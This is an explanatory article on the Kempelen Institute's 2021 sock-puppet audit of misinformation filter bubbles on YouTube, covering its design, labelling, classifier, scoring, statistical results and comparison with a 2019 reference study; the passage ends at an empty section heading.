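# The Kempelen Institute's audit of misinformation filter bubbles on YouTube

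## What the audit asked and how it worked

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) is a research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. In March 2021 its researchers ran an experiment on YouTube in which automated accounts watched videos promoting conspiracy theories, then videos debunking the same theories, and recorded what YouTube offered them throughout. Social scientists call this kind of experiment an audit, meaning a systematic test of a platform from outside to find out whether its algorithms do harm.

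Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) presented the results in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems (the software that picks what a platform shows each user). The conference accepted 18 percent of that year's submissions, according to KInIT, and gave this one its best paper award. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) used the same recordings in a longer journal version, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, which added results for YouTube's home page and traced the changes video by video. The journal version has the same ten authors plus one more, and appeared in print in March 2023.

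### What a filter bubble is

The term "filter bubble" comes from Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which warned that personalization would give each person "a unique universe of information". As Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Pariser worried about the loss of chance discoveries, about people's own ideas coming back to them as propaganda, and about sex and gossip crowding out other news. Researchers studying the filter bubble therefore looked for different things, and their findings conflicted. In *Filter bubble*, Axel Bruns (2019) saw little evidence that such bubbles exist, and noted that people who use search engines and social media seem, if anything, to have a more varied media diet than people who don't.

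Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, tried to fix this with a definition that a study can test. They define a filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of the recommendations a user receives. The decrease can be along any dimension of diversity, but it must result from choices made by the parties who shape the recommendations. A study therefore has to measure diversity at least twice to detect a bubble.

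Srba and colleagues adopted this definition and treated the misinformation filter bubble as a special case, in which the range of viewpoints shrinks and those that remain are false. They also treated the bubble as a matter of degree. An account is deeper in the bubble when more of what YouTube offers it supports false claims.

Albert and colleagues sort filter bubble studies by whether they examine what the system offers, what users do with those offers, or what users come to prefer. They place the 2019 YouTube audit by Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra in the first group. KInIT's audit belongs there too, since it copied much of that study's design. It used automated accounts, which have no beliefs, so it can measure exposure to false claims but not the effects of that exposure on users.

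### The questions

By 2021 several studies of how users enter a filter bubble had found that watching a series of misinformation videos brings more of them into the recommendations, and that following YouTube's "up next" suggestions can lead to very dubious material. Tomlein and colleagues knew of no audit that had examined how users get out. They asked whether YouTube stops recommending conspiracy videos when someone with a history full of them switches to credible ones, and how much credible viewing that takes.

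The team expected that watching the promoting videos would increase the misinformation YouTube offered, and that watching the debunking videos would then reduce it, eventually to below its starting level. In the journal version, they also expected each further video to shift the mix by about the same amount. Srba and colleagues had no earlier measurements to go on and chose a straight line because it is the easiest benchmark to interpret.

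They also asked whether YouTube had improved since the 2019 reference study. That study supplied their topics, their scores and the videos that were still online. A concern about oversight motivated both questions. Platforms had promised to act against misinformation, some of them under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, but the evidence that they were doing so came mainly from their own reports.

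### Why automated accounts

Outside researchers cannot inspect YouTube's code or logs, so they can only feed the system inputs and record the outputs. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) compared the possible designs for such audits in *Auditing Algorithms*. In one design, the sock-puppet audit, computer programs pose as users and supply the inputs. It developed from field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers send employers pairs of equivalent applications under different names and count the replies.

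A crowdsourced audit uses real people instead. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), for instance, used one to check how thoroughly YouTube had removed election misinformation. The data are more realistic, as Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues acknowledge in *Black-box Audit of YouTube's Video Recommendation*, a 2022 summary of their own audit, but they are also noisy. Volunteers have viewing histories that nobody can fully observe, they lose interest, and their data are private. It would also be awkward to ask them to watch 40 conspiracy videos. If a volunteer's recommendations fill up with such videos, the reason might be the algorithm or the volunteer's own taste. KInIT's automated accounts, which the team called agents, all followed one script, so a change in what they saw could not have come from a change in their preferences.

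The audit's design sacrificed some realism. KInIT's agents only searched for and watched videos. They never liked a video, subscribed to a channel, left a comment or clicked on anything YouTube recommended. The audit therefore measures how YouTube responds to a fixed selection of videos. It does not show where a person who follows the recommendations would end up, which is the scenario many people have in mind when they worry about filter bubbles. Each agent also had exactly one interest. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a later sock-puppet audit of TikTok, lists the same simplification among its own limitations, since real users have several overlapping interests. Morosini, Cen and colleagues, who let language models choose each account's actions in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), put the KInIT audit among those whose setting is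 "generally unrealistic".

Sock-puppet audits also raise a legal problem. Sandvig and colleagues thought they would rarely be workable because American computer-misuse law might treat the fake accounts as unauthorized access, and they preferred to pay real people to do the same clicking. Researchers still use such bots, though *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) acknowledges that they may breach a platform's terms of service.

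### One agent's run

Each run dealt with one of five conspiracy theories:

- 9/11: the authorities knew about or orchestrated the attacks, or a controlled demolition brought down the towers.
- Moon landing: NASA staged it.
- Chemtrails: the trails behind aircraft consist of dangerous chemicals, put there on purpose.
- Flat earth: the Earth is not a sphere, and we are being lied to about it.
- Vaccines: they cause a range of diseases, such as autism.

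For each topic, the team needed seed videos: 40 that promoted misinformation and 40 that debunked it. They re-labelled the videos from the 2019 reference study and found the rest through sources including YouTube search, other search engines and known misinformation websites. To limit bias, they took no more than three videos from any one channel.

A run then went as follows.

1. The agent opened a browser in private mode, with an ad blocker, and logged in to a YouTube account with an empty history. It saved the home page. Then it ran five searches on its topic, such as "9/11 conspiracy", in random order, saved the results and waited 20 minutes after each search. This gave a baseline.
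2. It watched the 40 promoting videos in random order, for at most 30 minutes each. After each video it saved the recommendations (the first 20 videos listed beside the one it had just watched), then went to the home page and saved that. After every second video it repeated the five searches.
3. It did the same with the 40 debunking videos.
4. It deleted the account's history, which freed the account for another run.

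Most of these numbers came from a pilot study. Two runs with identical settings shared only about 70 percent of their recommended videos, so the team ran ten agents per topic to average out the noise. A bubble effect appeared after 20 videos in some pilot runs and only after 30 or more in others, so the team chose 40. About 85 percent of the seed videos lasted roughly 30 minutes or less, and watching the longer ones to the end made no apparent difference. Search results barely changed from one video to the next, so searching after every second video was enough, and using five queries per topic limited the running time. Only the 20-minute wait came from earlier research, which had found that one search can affect the next for about 11 minutes.

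Those waits took up most of the time. A full run contains 205 searches with a 20-minute wait for each, or about 68 hours of waiting, compared with at most 40 hours of viewing. The ten agents for a topic ran in parallel and took about five days.

All the accounts had the same profile. The date of birth was 6 June 1990, the gender field was set to "rather not say", and the names combined unisex first names with common American surnames. The agents connected from a server in northern Virginia, to match the 2019 reference study. Because these details were held constant, they can't explain any change during a run. The results also describe one kind of user, and Srba and colleagues warn that other groups might see something different.

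Reusing accounts is a weaker point in the design. The 2019 team created 150 fresh accounts, whereas KInIT reused accounts after clearing their history with Google's delete button. The researchers first tested the button by watching five videos on each of a few topics, pressing it and looking for traces in the home page, the recommendations and the search results. They found none, but an agent built up a history of 80 videos, and a test with five is weak evidence that a history of that size disappears completely.

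The 50 runs took place between 2 and 31 March 2021. The agents watched 3,951 videos, about 1 percent short of the planned 4,000, and saved 78,763 recommendations, 201,404 search results and 116,479 home page entries. Many of these were repeats, so the search results contained only 942 different videos and the whole collection contained 17,405.

### Labelling the videos

Five of the authors watched and labelled 2,914 of those 17,405 videos. These were a sixth of the different videos, but YouTube showed some of them so often that they made up almost two thirds of everything the agents saw. The annotators used a detailed set of codes extended from the 2019 scheme, then reduced the codes to three labels.

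| Label | Score | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting | +1 | Videos that support misinformation, on the run's own topic or on another |
| Neutral | 0 | Videos that discuss misinformation without taking a side, and videos with no misinformation in them at all |
| Debunking | -1 | Videos that argue against misinformation, and videos that mock it |
| Discarded | none | Videos not in English and without English subtitles, videos whose stance the annotators could not determine, and videos no longer on YouTube |

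The neutral label is broad enough to cover a filmed debate between flat-earthers and scientists, original news footage of 9/11 and a guide to bacon. Of the 2,914 videos, 244 promoted misinformation, 628 debunked it, 184 discussed it neutrally and 1,829 had nothing to do with it. The remaining 29 were left out. The 628 include videos that mock misinformation, which the team also coded separately because they are popular and might deserve a study of their own. The score treats a video that laughs at flat-earthers the same as one that answers them, and doesn't measure whether the two have the same effect.

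At least two annotators labelled each seed video from the 2019 reference study, to test how much the labels depended on the person assigning them. The KInIT team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.815 among KInIT's annotators and 0.688 between them and the 2019 team. The second figure is decent, but labelling could still account for part of any difference between the two studies. After this test, a single annotator labelled each new video and passed hard cases, roughly one in every 10 to 20, to a colleague.

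The annotators labelled every search result, but they had time to label recommendations at only three points in each run: beside the first two promoting videos (S1), the last two promoting videos (E1) and the last two debunking videos (E2). Recommendations appear only beside a video, so the agent had already opened a conspiracy video by S1, and the account was no longer without a history. Comparing E2 with S1 or E1 mixes the effect of the account's history with the effect of the video on the screen, because the agent had a debunking video open at E2 and a promoting video open at the other two points. S1 and E1 can be compared more cleanly.

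### The classifier

The conference paper left out the home page, which had produced the largest number of different videos and the most varied ones. For the journal version, Srba and colleagues trained a machine learning model to label the videos the annotators had not reached, adapting a classifier that Kostantinos Papadamou and colleagues had built to detect pseudoscience on YouTube. The model converts a video's title and description, transcript and top 200 comments into lists of numbers, which a small neural network uses to assign one of the three labels.

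The team trained the classifier on 2,622 hand-labelled videos, including the seed videos, and tested it by cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the videos, testing on the other tenth, and rotating until every video has been tested. The classifier matched 82 percent of the human labels, compared with the 56 percent it would have matched by labelling every video neutral.

The classifier did worst on videos promoting misinformation, which matter most to the audit. It correctly labelled 262 of 405, a recall of 0.65. It labelled another 75 as neutral and 68 as debunking, and each of those 68 errors changes a video's score from +1 to -1. It made about as many errors in the opposite direction, labelling 66 of the 758 debunking videos as promoting.

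The classifier then labelled 13,801 further videos from the home page and the top ten recommendations, 47 percent of them as debunking, compared with 22 percent of the videos labelled by the annotators. The classifier's known error rates do not explain the gap, since applying them to the annotators' mix of videos would give a debunking share of about 21 percent. The further videos may contain more debunking because they come from different parts of the site and different moments in the runs, or the classifier may perform worse on them than it did in testing. The annotators did not label a separate sample of home page videos, so the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The home page results therefore deserve less confidence than those for search.

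A wrong label could falsely mark a creator as a conspiracy theorist, so the team had colleagues double-check doubtful hand labels and did not publish the classifier's labels for individual videos. To avoid boosting misinformation, they chose only videos that already had at least 1,000 views and told annotators to watch each video online no more than once, or twice for a re-check. They also scheduled breaks for the annotators and gave them a questionnaire on belief in conspiracy theories, which showed no tendency toward such beliefs in any of them at the end of the study.

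### The two scores

With labels in hand, the team could give any list of videos a number between -1 (all debunking) and +1 (all promoting). Lower is better. The normalized score is the plain average of the labels. The second score, SERP-MS, short for "search result page misinformation score", gives more weight to videos near the top. In a list of n results, the label of the first counts n times, the label of the second n - 1 times, and so on down to the last, which counts once. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights keeps the result between -1 and +1:

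SERP-MS = [n × x₁ + (n - 1) × x₂ + … + 1 × xₙ] / [n(n + 1)/2]

Here x₁ is the label of the first result, x₂ of the second, and so on.

Suppose a search returns five videos labelled +1, 0, 0, -1 and -1, in that order. The labels add up to -1, so the normalized score is -1/5, or -0.2, and the list appears to lean towards debunking. SERP-MS weights the videos by rank, using 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The weighted total is 5 + 0 + 0 - 2 - 1 = 2 and the weights sum to 15, so the score is 2/15, or about +0.13. By this measure the same list leans towards misinformation, because the one promoting video comes first. The team used SERP-MS for search results, and the normalized score for the top ten recommendations and the top ten videos on the home page.

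Neither score measures diversity, even though the definition of a filter bubble that Srba and colleagues adopted depends on it. A list of ten debunking videos is as uniform as a list of ten promoting ones, yet it earns the best possible score. Five promoting and five debunking videos average 0, and so do ten neutral ones. A score can also improve even if all the misinformation remains. If a list has one promoting video and nine neutral ones, replacing the neutral videos with debunking ones lowers the normalized score from +0.1 to -0.8.

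## Whether bubbles formed and whether debunking videos burst them

The audit found no misinformation filter bubble in YouTube's search results. Bubbles formed in the recommendations for two of the five topics, 9/11 and vaccines, and shrank after the agents watched the debunking videos. The home page results are harder to interpret.

All these findings come from comparing scores at S1, E1 and E2. The score should rise between S1 and E1 if a bubble forms, then fall between E1 and E2 if debunking videos burst it. The team checked each change with the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every score from one point with every score from the other and counts how often the first is higher. Testing five topics gives five chances of a fluke, so the team treated a change in a single topic as significant only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed) was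 below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05.

The table combines the search and recommendation scores from Tomlein and colleagues with the home page findings of Srba and colleagues. The conference paper gives the promoting share of recommendations only for 9/11 and vaccines. The share for chemtrails and flat earth can be calculated, because the normalized score is the promoting share minus the debunking share.

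| Topic | Search score at S1, E1, E2 | Recommendation score at S1, E1, E2 | Promoting share of recommendations | Home page from S1 to E1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9/11 | -0.07, -0.06, -0.11 | 0.10, 0.42, 0.07 | 14%, 43%, 13% | Significantly worse |
| Chemtrails | -0.45, -0.47, -0.49 | 0.00, 0.05, -0.15 | about 0%, 8%, 4% | Significantly worse |
| Flat earth | -0.27, -0.41, -0.45 | -0.17, -0.06, -0.47 | about 2%, 10%, 1% | Not significantly worse |
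| Moon landing | -0.57, -0.57, -0.59 | -0.20, -0.40, -0.42 | not given | Not significantly worse |
| Vaccines | -0.60, -0.63, -0.68 | -0.10, 0.04, -0.37 | 2%, 13%, 0% | Not significantly worse |

### Search

Every search score in the table is below zero, meaning the results leaned towards debunking in all five topics, both before and after the agents watched 40 conspiracy videos. This held even though the queries included "moon landing fake" and "flat earth proof". The average across all topics improved from -0.39 at S1 to -0.42 at E1, a statistically significant change. Flat earth was the only individual topic to change significantly. Its score improved because videos promoting the theory disappeared from the results of three queries.

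The debunking phase then made little difference. The average reached -0.46 at E2, which was significantly better than at S1 but not significantly better than at E1.

The two versions of the study differ on how many topics improved between the start and the end. Tomlein and colleagues reported a significant improvement in four topics, all except 9/11, and repeated this in their 2022 summary. In the journal version, Srba and colleagues reported it in only two, flat earth and vaccines. They gave no reason for the change. The conference paper describes its tests as two-sided, but its p-values are about half the later ones, which suggests that a software default caused the difference. In older versions of SciPy, a scientific computing library for Python, the Mann-Whitney function returned half the two-sided p-value unless the user specified which kind of test to run.

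The published numbers support this explanation. For chemtrails, ten agents running five queries produced 50 scores at each point, which makes 2,500 pairs. The paper reports a U of 915 and a p-value of 0.0097, but the two-sided p-value for that U is about 0.02. Doubling the printed values pushes chemtrails and the moon landing over the 0.01 threshold and leaves only the two topics in the journal version below it. It also removes the only significant improvement in search during the debunking phase, because the p-value for vaccines rises from 0.0054 to 0.0108. The p-values for recommendations pass the same check, so the problem seems to affect only the search results for single topics.

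Debunking videos explain little of the improvement for flat earth, one of the two that remain. The flat earth score fell by 0.18 over the whole run, and 0.14 of that drop came before the agents had watched any debunking videos. The other remaining improvement is for vaccines, where the debunking share of the results rose from 61 to 67 percent during the debunking phase.

### Recommendations

The recommendations matched the team's expectations more closely. Their average score rose from -0.07 at S1 to 0.01 at E1, then fell to -0.27 at E2.

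The rise was small and came mostly from two topics. For 9/11, the promoting share of the top ten recommendations rose from 14 to 43 percent, and Tomlein and colleagues noted that this topic also led to misinformation on other subjects. For vaccines, the share rose from 2 to 13 percent. "Bubble" is a strong word for that, and even for 9/11, more than half of the recommendations at E1 were neutral, although only about 1 percent were debunking. The scores for chemtrails and flat earth got slightly worse, but not significantly, while the moon landing score improved from -0.20 to -0.40.

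After the debunking videos, the 9/11 share dropped to 13 percent, about where it had started, and the vaccine share dropped to zero. Scores improved significantly between E1 and E2 for every topic except the moon landing. Scores at E2 were also significantly better than at S1 for chemtrails, flat earth and vaccines.

The evidence for an overall rise between S1 and E1 is weaker than for the 9/11 result. The p-value for the overall rise was 0.04, and the test treats all the scores as independent, although each agent supplied two scores at every point and the same agents appear at both. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), a later audit, compared each account with its own earlier state, which suits this kind of data better. The 9/11 result, with a p-value of about 0.00003, would probably remain significant under any reasonable test.

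### The home page

Srba and colleagues found that the home page worsened significantly for 9/11 and chemtrails, but not for vaccines. The 9/11 score rose from -0.15 at S1 to 0.03 at E1, and its drop to 0.00 at E2 was not significant.

These scores depend heavily on the classifier that labelled most of the home page videos. An unfinished draft of the journal article, Simko (2022), uses the same home page recordings but labels from an earlier version of the classifier. In that draft, the 9/11 score goes from 0.02 to 0.26, then down to 0.06, and the recovery is highly significant.

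The starting score of -0.15 in the journal version also looks odd. It means that at least 15 percent of the videos on the home page were labelled as debunking when the accounts had almost no history. The earlier classifier put that share at zero. The later classifier assigned the debunking label much more often than the human annotators did, so it may have mislabelled ordinary videos here.

In the draft, while the agents watched chemtrail conspiracy videos, the promoting share of their home pages rose from 5 to 13 percent, and the debunking share rose from 1 to 10 percent. For flat earth, both shares rose from 2 to 10 percent. The two increases cancelled out, so the scores barely moved. Some videos labelled as debunking must actually be promoting, but at the error rates in the draft, this would explain only two or three of the eight or nine percentage points by which the debunking share rose.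 If the rest is real, YouTube was responding to the subject of the videos the agents watched at least as much as to their stance.

Topic alone strongly affects recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* counted every home page recommendation on an account's assigned topic. The share of these recommendations rose significantly for every topic and ended at between 20 percent (alt-right) and 37 percent (antitheism).

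### How quickly the scores changed

For the journal version, the team also wanted to know whether each video shifted the mix by about the same amount. Their measure, DIFF-TO-LINEAR, starts from a straight line between the score at the beginning of a phase and the score at its end. It then adds up the differences between the actual scores and that line:

DIFF-TO-LINEAR = (s₁ - l₁) + (s₂ - l₂) + … + (sₙ - lₙ)

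Here s₁ is the score after the first video of the phase and l₁ is the height of the line at that point. A steady change gives a total near zero. A positive total means the scores were mostly above the line, so in the promoting phase they worsened early. In the debunking phase, a negative total means they improved early.

Suppose a score falls from 0 to -0.4 over 40 debunking videos. If it falls by 0.01 per video, DIFF-TO-LINEAR is 0. If the whole drop comes after the first video, the score is 0.39 below the line at that point, 0.38 below it after the second video, and so on, so DIFF-TO-LINEAR is -7.8, the sum of these differences.

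The draft's figures show how the change in recommendations during the debunking phase differed from a straight line, with negative values meaning faster early improvement. The figure was -5.62 for flat earth and -4.37 for vaccines. In both topics the score fell by 0.41 between E1 and E2, and an instant drop of that size would have given about -8, so much of the improvement came early. The exception was 9/11, where recommendations improved slightly more slowly than a straight line (0.80).

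Srba and colleagues reported that the score dropped suddenly as soon as the agents started watching the debunking videos. They concluded that YouTube's recommendations depend strongly on the videos a user has just watched.

For the recommendations, an even simpler explanation is that the video on the screen changed. If YouTube ignored viewing history and just listed videos similar to the one on the screen, the score would still drop at the first debunking video. This would also explain why the overall score rose by only 0.08 during the promoting phase, when the same kind of video was open at both measurements, but fell by 0.28 during the debunking phase, when the kind of video changed. History must have had some effect, since the 9/11 recommendations got much worse while the agents watched only promoting videos. But the figures don't show how much of the later improvement came from history.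 The team could have separated the two effects by having each agent open one more promoting video at the end of its run.

The home page is a better test because no video is open there. According to Simko, the sudden drop appeared on the home page too in most topics, which suggests that YouTube gave the latest videos far more weight than the 40 before them. This again relies on the classifier's labels. It would also mean that the improvement could disappear as quickly as it came. No agent went back to conspiracy videos after the debunking phase, so the audit did not test whether a burst bubble stays burst. (Later researchers measured directly how fast YouTube forgets a viewing history.)

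### Whether debunking helps "in practically all cases"

Tomlein and colleagues concluded that debunking videos reduce the misinformation users see "in practically all cases", and the journal version repeats the claim. The share of videos that promote misinformation is a more direct test than a score, because a score can improve while all the misinformation remains.

The recommendations support the claim fairly well. The share of promoting videos fell between E1 and E2 in all four topics for which it is known, although part of the drop may be due to the switch to debunking videos on the screen. For the moon landing, the score changed by only 0.02.

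The comparison with the start of the run is less favourable. Tomlein and colleagues described the chemtrails recommendations as ending in a better state than they began. The score improved from 0.00 to -0.15 because debunking videos, absent at S1, made up 19 percent of the list at E2, but the share of promoting videos also rose, from about 0 to about 4 percent. Similarly, the large improvement for flat earth came almost entirely from debunking videos, whose share rose from 19 to 48 percent, while the promoting share fell from about 2 to about 1 percent.

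The moon landing home page is the clearest case of a score improving without a reduction in misinformation. In the journal version, promoting videos made up 2 percent of the page at both E1 and E2, while debunking videos rose from 18 to 36 percent. The moon landing score for search also improved slightly, because debunking videos moved up the results for one query.

An extra debunking video may still help even if the viewer sees just as much misinformation, because it offers an alternative to click on beside a conspiracy video. In several of these cases, that is the only benefit the figures show.

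### The missing comparison group

Neither version of the study describes a comparison group of agents that watched neutral videos, or stopped watching, after the videos promoting misinformation. Without such a group, it is hard to say how much of any change was due to the debunking videos.

Watching 40 videos on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, might have removed 9/11 conspiracy videos from the recommendations as well as debunking videos did. The 9/11 results offer some support for this, because neutral videos took most of the vacated places. The share of promoting videos fell by 30 percentage points, while the neutral share rose by 26, from 56 to 82 percent. If any new interest pushes out the old one, someone in a bubble could escape it by watching videos on another subject instead of rebuttals.

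Time is another possible cause, because the runs for a topic took about five days, during which creators could upload or delete videos and YouTube could change its rankings for everyone. The flat earth search results improved while the agents were watching flat earth propaganda, which is hard to explain as a response to their viewing. Running the same searches from accounts that watched no videos would have shown whether the results had changed for everyone.

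Such a group is feasible. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tested whether reading news articles on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Five groups of automated accounts visited different kinds of articles, and a sixth visited none. For KInIT, a third phase or a second set of agents would have added days to each topic and thousands of videos to label.

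### Getting out without a script

The agents only searched for and watched videos, which limits what the results imply for real users. In their 2022 summary, Tomlein and colleagues call for agents modelled on the habits of real types of user. Real users could end up in deeper bubbles than any the audit found, because clicking on a recommended conspiracy video may lead YouTube to recommend more.

The authors also list the choice of topics as a limitation. They kept the five topics from the 2019 reference study so they could compare results. The audit therefore left out newer conspiracy theories such as QAnon and covered COVID-19 only through claims about vaccines.

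The script matters even more for bursting bubbles than for forming them, because it supplied the agents with 40 debunking videos. Discover Magazine's *How to Burst A Filter Bubble* reported that bubbles are easy to burst, but added that users have to know that debunking videos exist and find them. For 9/11, the recommendations would have been little help, since only about one in every hundred at E1 was a debunking video. Search would have helped more, but only for people who wanted to look. Even at E1, 11 percent of the results for the plain query "9/11" were debunking videos, and in the other four topics the search results leaned clearly towards debunking throughout.

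## Whether YouTube had improved since 2019

KInIT expected to find less misinformation in March 2021 than the reference study had found in mid-2019, because YouTube had promised to curb it. Instead, the average scores were slightly worse, though the change was small enough to be due to chance. Results on vaccines got clearly worse, while recommendations on the moon landing improved.

### YouTube's promises

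In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would start recommending less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Advanced Television's *YouTube tweaks recommendations* (2019) quoted the company's examples of harmful misinformation, which included claims that the Earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about 9/11. The change therefore explicitly targeted two of the audit's five topics.

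YouTube soon reported progress. In June 2019, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the watch time such videos got from recommendations had fallen by over 50 percent in the United States. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported more than 30 changes since January and an average drop of 70 percent, this time only for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube changed its misinformation policies again in 2020, and Tomlein and colleagues cited a YouTube post from that year, on managing harmful conspiracy theories, as their reason for predicting better scores.

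But the reference study came too late to show what YouTube was like before these promises. By the company's figures, watch time had halved by June 2019, about when the study ran. If the June and December figures are comparable, the baseline already reflected most of the 70 percent drop.

YouTube's figures also differ from the audit's because they cover all American viewers, whereas KInIT's agents had watched 40 conspiracy videos in a row. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put borderline content at a fraction of 1 percent of what American viewers watched. The company's figures and the audit's could both be right if YouTube had sharply cut recommendations of borderline content for the average viewer but changed little for people with a history like the agents'.

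### The 2019 reference study

Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, investigated whether a user's age, gender, location or viewing history affects how much misinformation YouTube shows them. Juneja and Mitra (2020) described the same experiments more briefly in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*. The team started from Wikipedia's pages on conspiracy theories and used Google Trends to pick the five topics that people searched for most on YouTube between 2016 and 2018.

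In the first experiments, new accounts with no viewing history ran 49 searches. Age, gender and location made no significant difference to the results, so KInIT gave all its agents the same profile.

The team then gave 150 accounts a viewing history, 30 for each topic. For each topic, ten accounts watched the 20 most popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory, ten watched neutral videos and ten watched debunking videos. This design had the comparison groups that KInIT's lacked, but no account switched between kinds of video, so it could not test how users get out of a bubble. The team recorded the "up next" video, the five recommendations below it and, after the viewing ended, the search results.

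Juneja and Mitra reported a filter bubble in the recommendations for every topic except vaccines, but their detailed results are more mixed. For 9/11, accounts that watched videos promoting misinformation got more of it than both other groups, which fits a filter bubble. For the moon landing, these accounts did not get significantly more than the accounts that watched debunking videos. For flat earth, they got more misinformation in the "up next" position but less in the five recommendations below it.

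For vaccines, by contrast, accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos were recommended less misinformation than the other groups, though their search results contained slightly more. Juneja and Mitra attributed the better recommendations to YouTube's efforts against anti-vaccine content. Juneja (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, notes that several platforms, including YouTube, had pledged early in 2019 to act on vaccine misinformation. The vaccine baseline therefore came from a topic that YouTube had just singled out.

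### The scores in 2019 and 2021

KInIT compared the two studies after the accounts had watched the videos promoting misinformation. For search, the researchers used the top ten results for the queries both teams had run. For recommendations, they used the first six videos, because the 2019 team recorded no more than that. The table shows Srba and colleagues' published scores.

| Topic | Search score, 2019 and 2021 | Recommendation score, 2019 and 2021 | Significant change |
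| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9/11 | -0.16, -0.06 | 0.14, 0.26 | None |
| Chemtrails | -0.20, -0.47 | 0.05, 0.03 | None |
| Flat earth | -0.58, -0.41 | -0.16, -0.15 | None |
| Moon landing | -0.60, -0.59 | -0.08, -0.32 | Recommendations better |
| Vaccines | -0.80, -0.63 | -0.28, 0.00 | Both worse |
| All topics | -0.46, -0.42 | -0.07, -0.04 | None |

The vaccine search results got worse between 2019 and 2021, mainly because neutral videos replaced debunking ones. The debunking share fell from 85 to 61 percent, while the neutral share rose from 12 to 35 percent. The remaining share, videos promoting misinformation, rose only from about 3 to 4 percent.

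The vaccine recommendations contained more misinformation than in 2019. The share of videos promoting it rose from 1 to 8 percent, while the share debunking it fell from 29 to 9 percent. The change was largest in the "up next" position, where debunking videos fell from 77 to 19 percent and promoting videos rose from 1 to 11 percent.

For the moon landing, debunking videos rose from 23 to 40 percent of the recommendations. Judging by the scores, videos promoting misinformation fell from about 15 to about 8 percent, so part of the improvement came from a reduction in misinformation.

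Both versions of KInIT's paper also describe 9/11 as partially worse and chemtrails as somewhat better, but neither change was significant. The share of 9/11 recommendations that promoted misinformation rose from 18 to 27 percent. The chemtrails search score improved by 0.27, the largest change in any search score, because videos promoting misinformation fell from 45 to 12 percent of the results for two queries. The Mann-Whitney test does not account for the size of the gap between two scores, so a large change in a few queries may not produce a significant result. Each topic had at most five shared queries, so one or two of them can also move the average. For flat earth, the results of two queries got much worse while the others improved.

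The comparison also covers only the first six recommendations, which leaves out a lot of misinformation. In 2021, videos promoting misinformation made up 27 percent of the first six recommendations for 9/11 but 43 percent of the first ten, so about two thirds of the videos in seventh to tenth place must have promoted it. There are no 2019 figures for those positions, so the comparison can't show whether that part of the list had improved.

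### Changes in the platform and changes in the videos

A score can change because YouTube alters its algorithm or its rules, or because creators upload different videos, even if the algorithm stays the same. Srba and colleagues suspected that new content explained most of the differences, but they had no reliable way to separate the two causes.

Some of the audit's examples have little to do with YouTube's policies. Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title, and it appeared in the results for that topic. A pop song counts as neutral, so if it replaces a conspiracy video, the score improves without any action against misinformation. On the flat earth topic, a single conspiracy channel had become more active. The query "flat earth british" returned more videos promoting the theory, probably because channels with similar names had posted new videos.

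Srba and colleagues thought that new videos about COVID-19 might explain the shift from debunking to neutral search results. The pandemic began after the 2019 study, and by March 2021 vaccines were a major news story.

The same explanation might apply to part of the change in recommendations. In *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), Google wrote that people watching borderline videos might see more videos from authoritative sources, such as top news channels, in the "watch next" panel. A news channel's video about vaccines might well have rebutted anti-vaccine claims in 2019, but in 2021 it could just as easily have been a report on the vaccine rollout, which KInIT's annotators would have labelled neutral. YouTube could therefore have scored worse in 2021 while following the same policy. This is speculative, and it would not explain why videos promoting misinformation also became more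 common.

One partial test would be to repeat the comparison using only videos uploaded before the 2019 study. If the conspiracy videos had dropped in the rankings relative to the debunking videos, a change in the algorithm would be a more likely cause. Both teams published lists of the videos they labelled, but neither version of KInIT's paper includes this test.

### Differences between the two experiments

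Srba and colleagues considered the two designs similar enough for a direct comparison, but several differences could have affected the results.

The most important difference between the 2019 and 2021 figures is the length of the viewing history. The 2019 figures average the recommendations beside the last 10 of 20 promoting videos, while the 2021 figures use the last 2 of 40. Since some bubbles in KInIT's pilot study took 30 videos or more to appear, the longer history could make YouTube look worse in 2021 even if it had not changed, or hide a modest improvement. KInIT recorded recommendations throughout each run, so labelling those beside the 11th to 20th videos would have given a closer match.

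The 2019 accounts watched all their videos before searching, whereas KInIT's agents searched after every second video. By the end of the promoting phase, each agent had run every query 20 times. These repeated searches could have influenced what YouTube showed the agents, despite the waits between them.

The 2019 team also used new accounts, so any history that survived KInIT's resets could have affected the comparison. The differences in labelling could have affected it too. KInIT's agents used Chrome, and the earlier team's used Firefox.

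These problems make it hard to judge YouTube's policies from the comparison. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, whose authors include two members of the 2019 team, cites it as evidence that writing a policy is not the same as enforcing it. In contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *YouTube Report 2022* (2022) credits the changes of 2019 with reducing recommendations of conspiratorial and false content. Both could be right, because YouTube could have made most of its progress before the reference study. KInIT's figures show no sign of a large improvement between mid-2019 and March 2021, but they can't rule out a small one.

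### Removed videos and later rules

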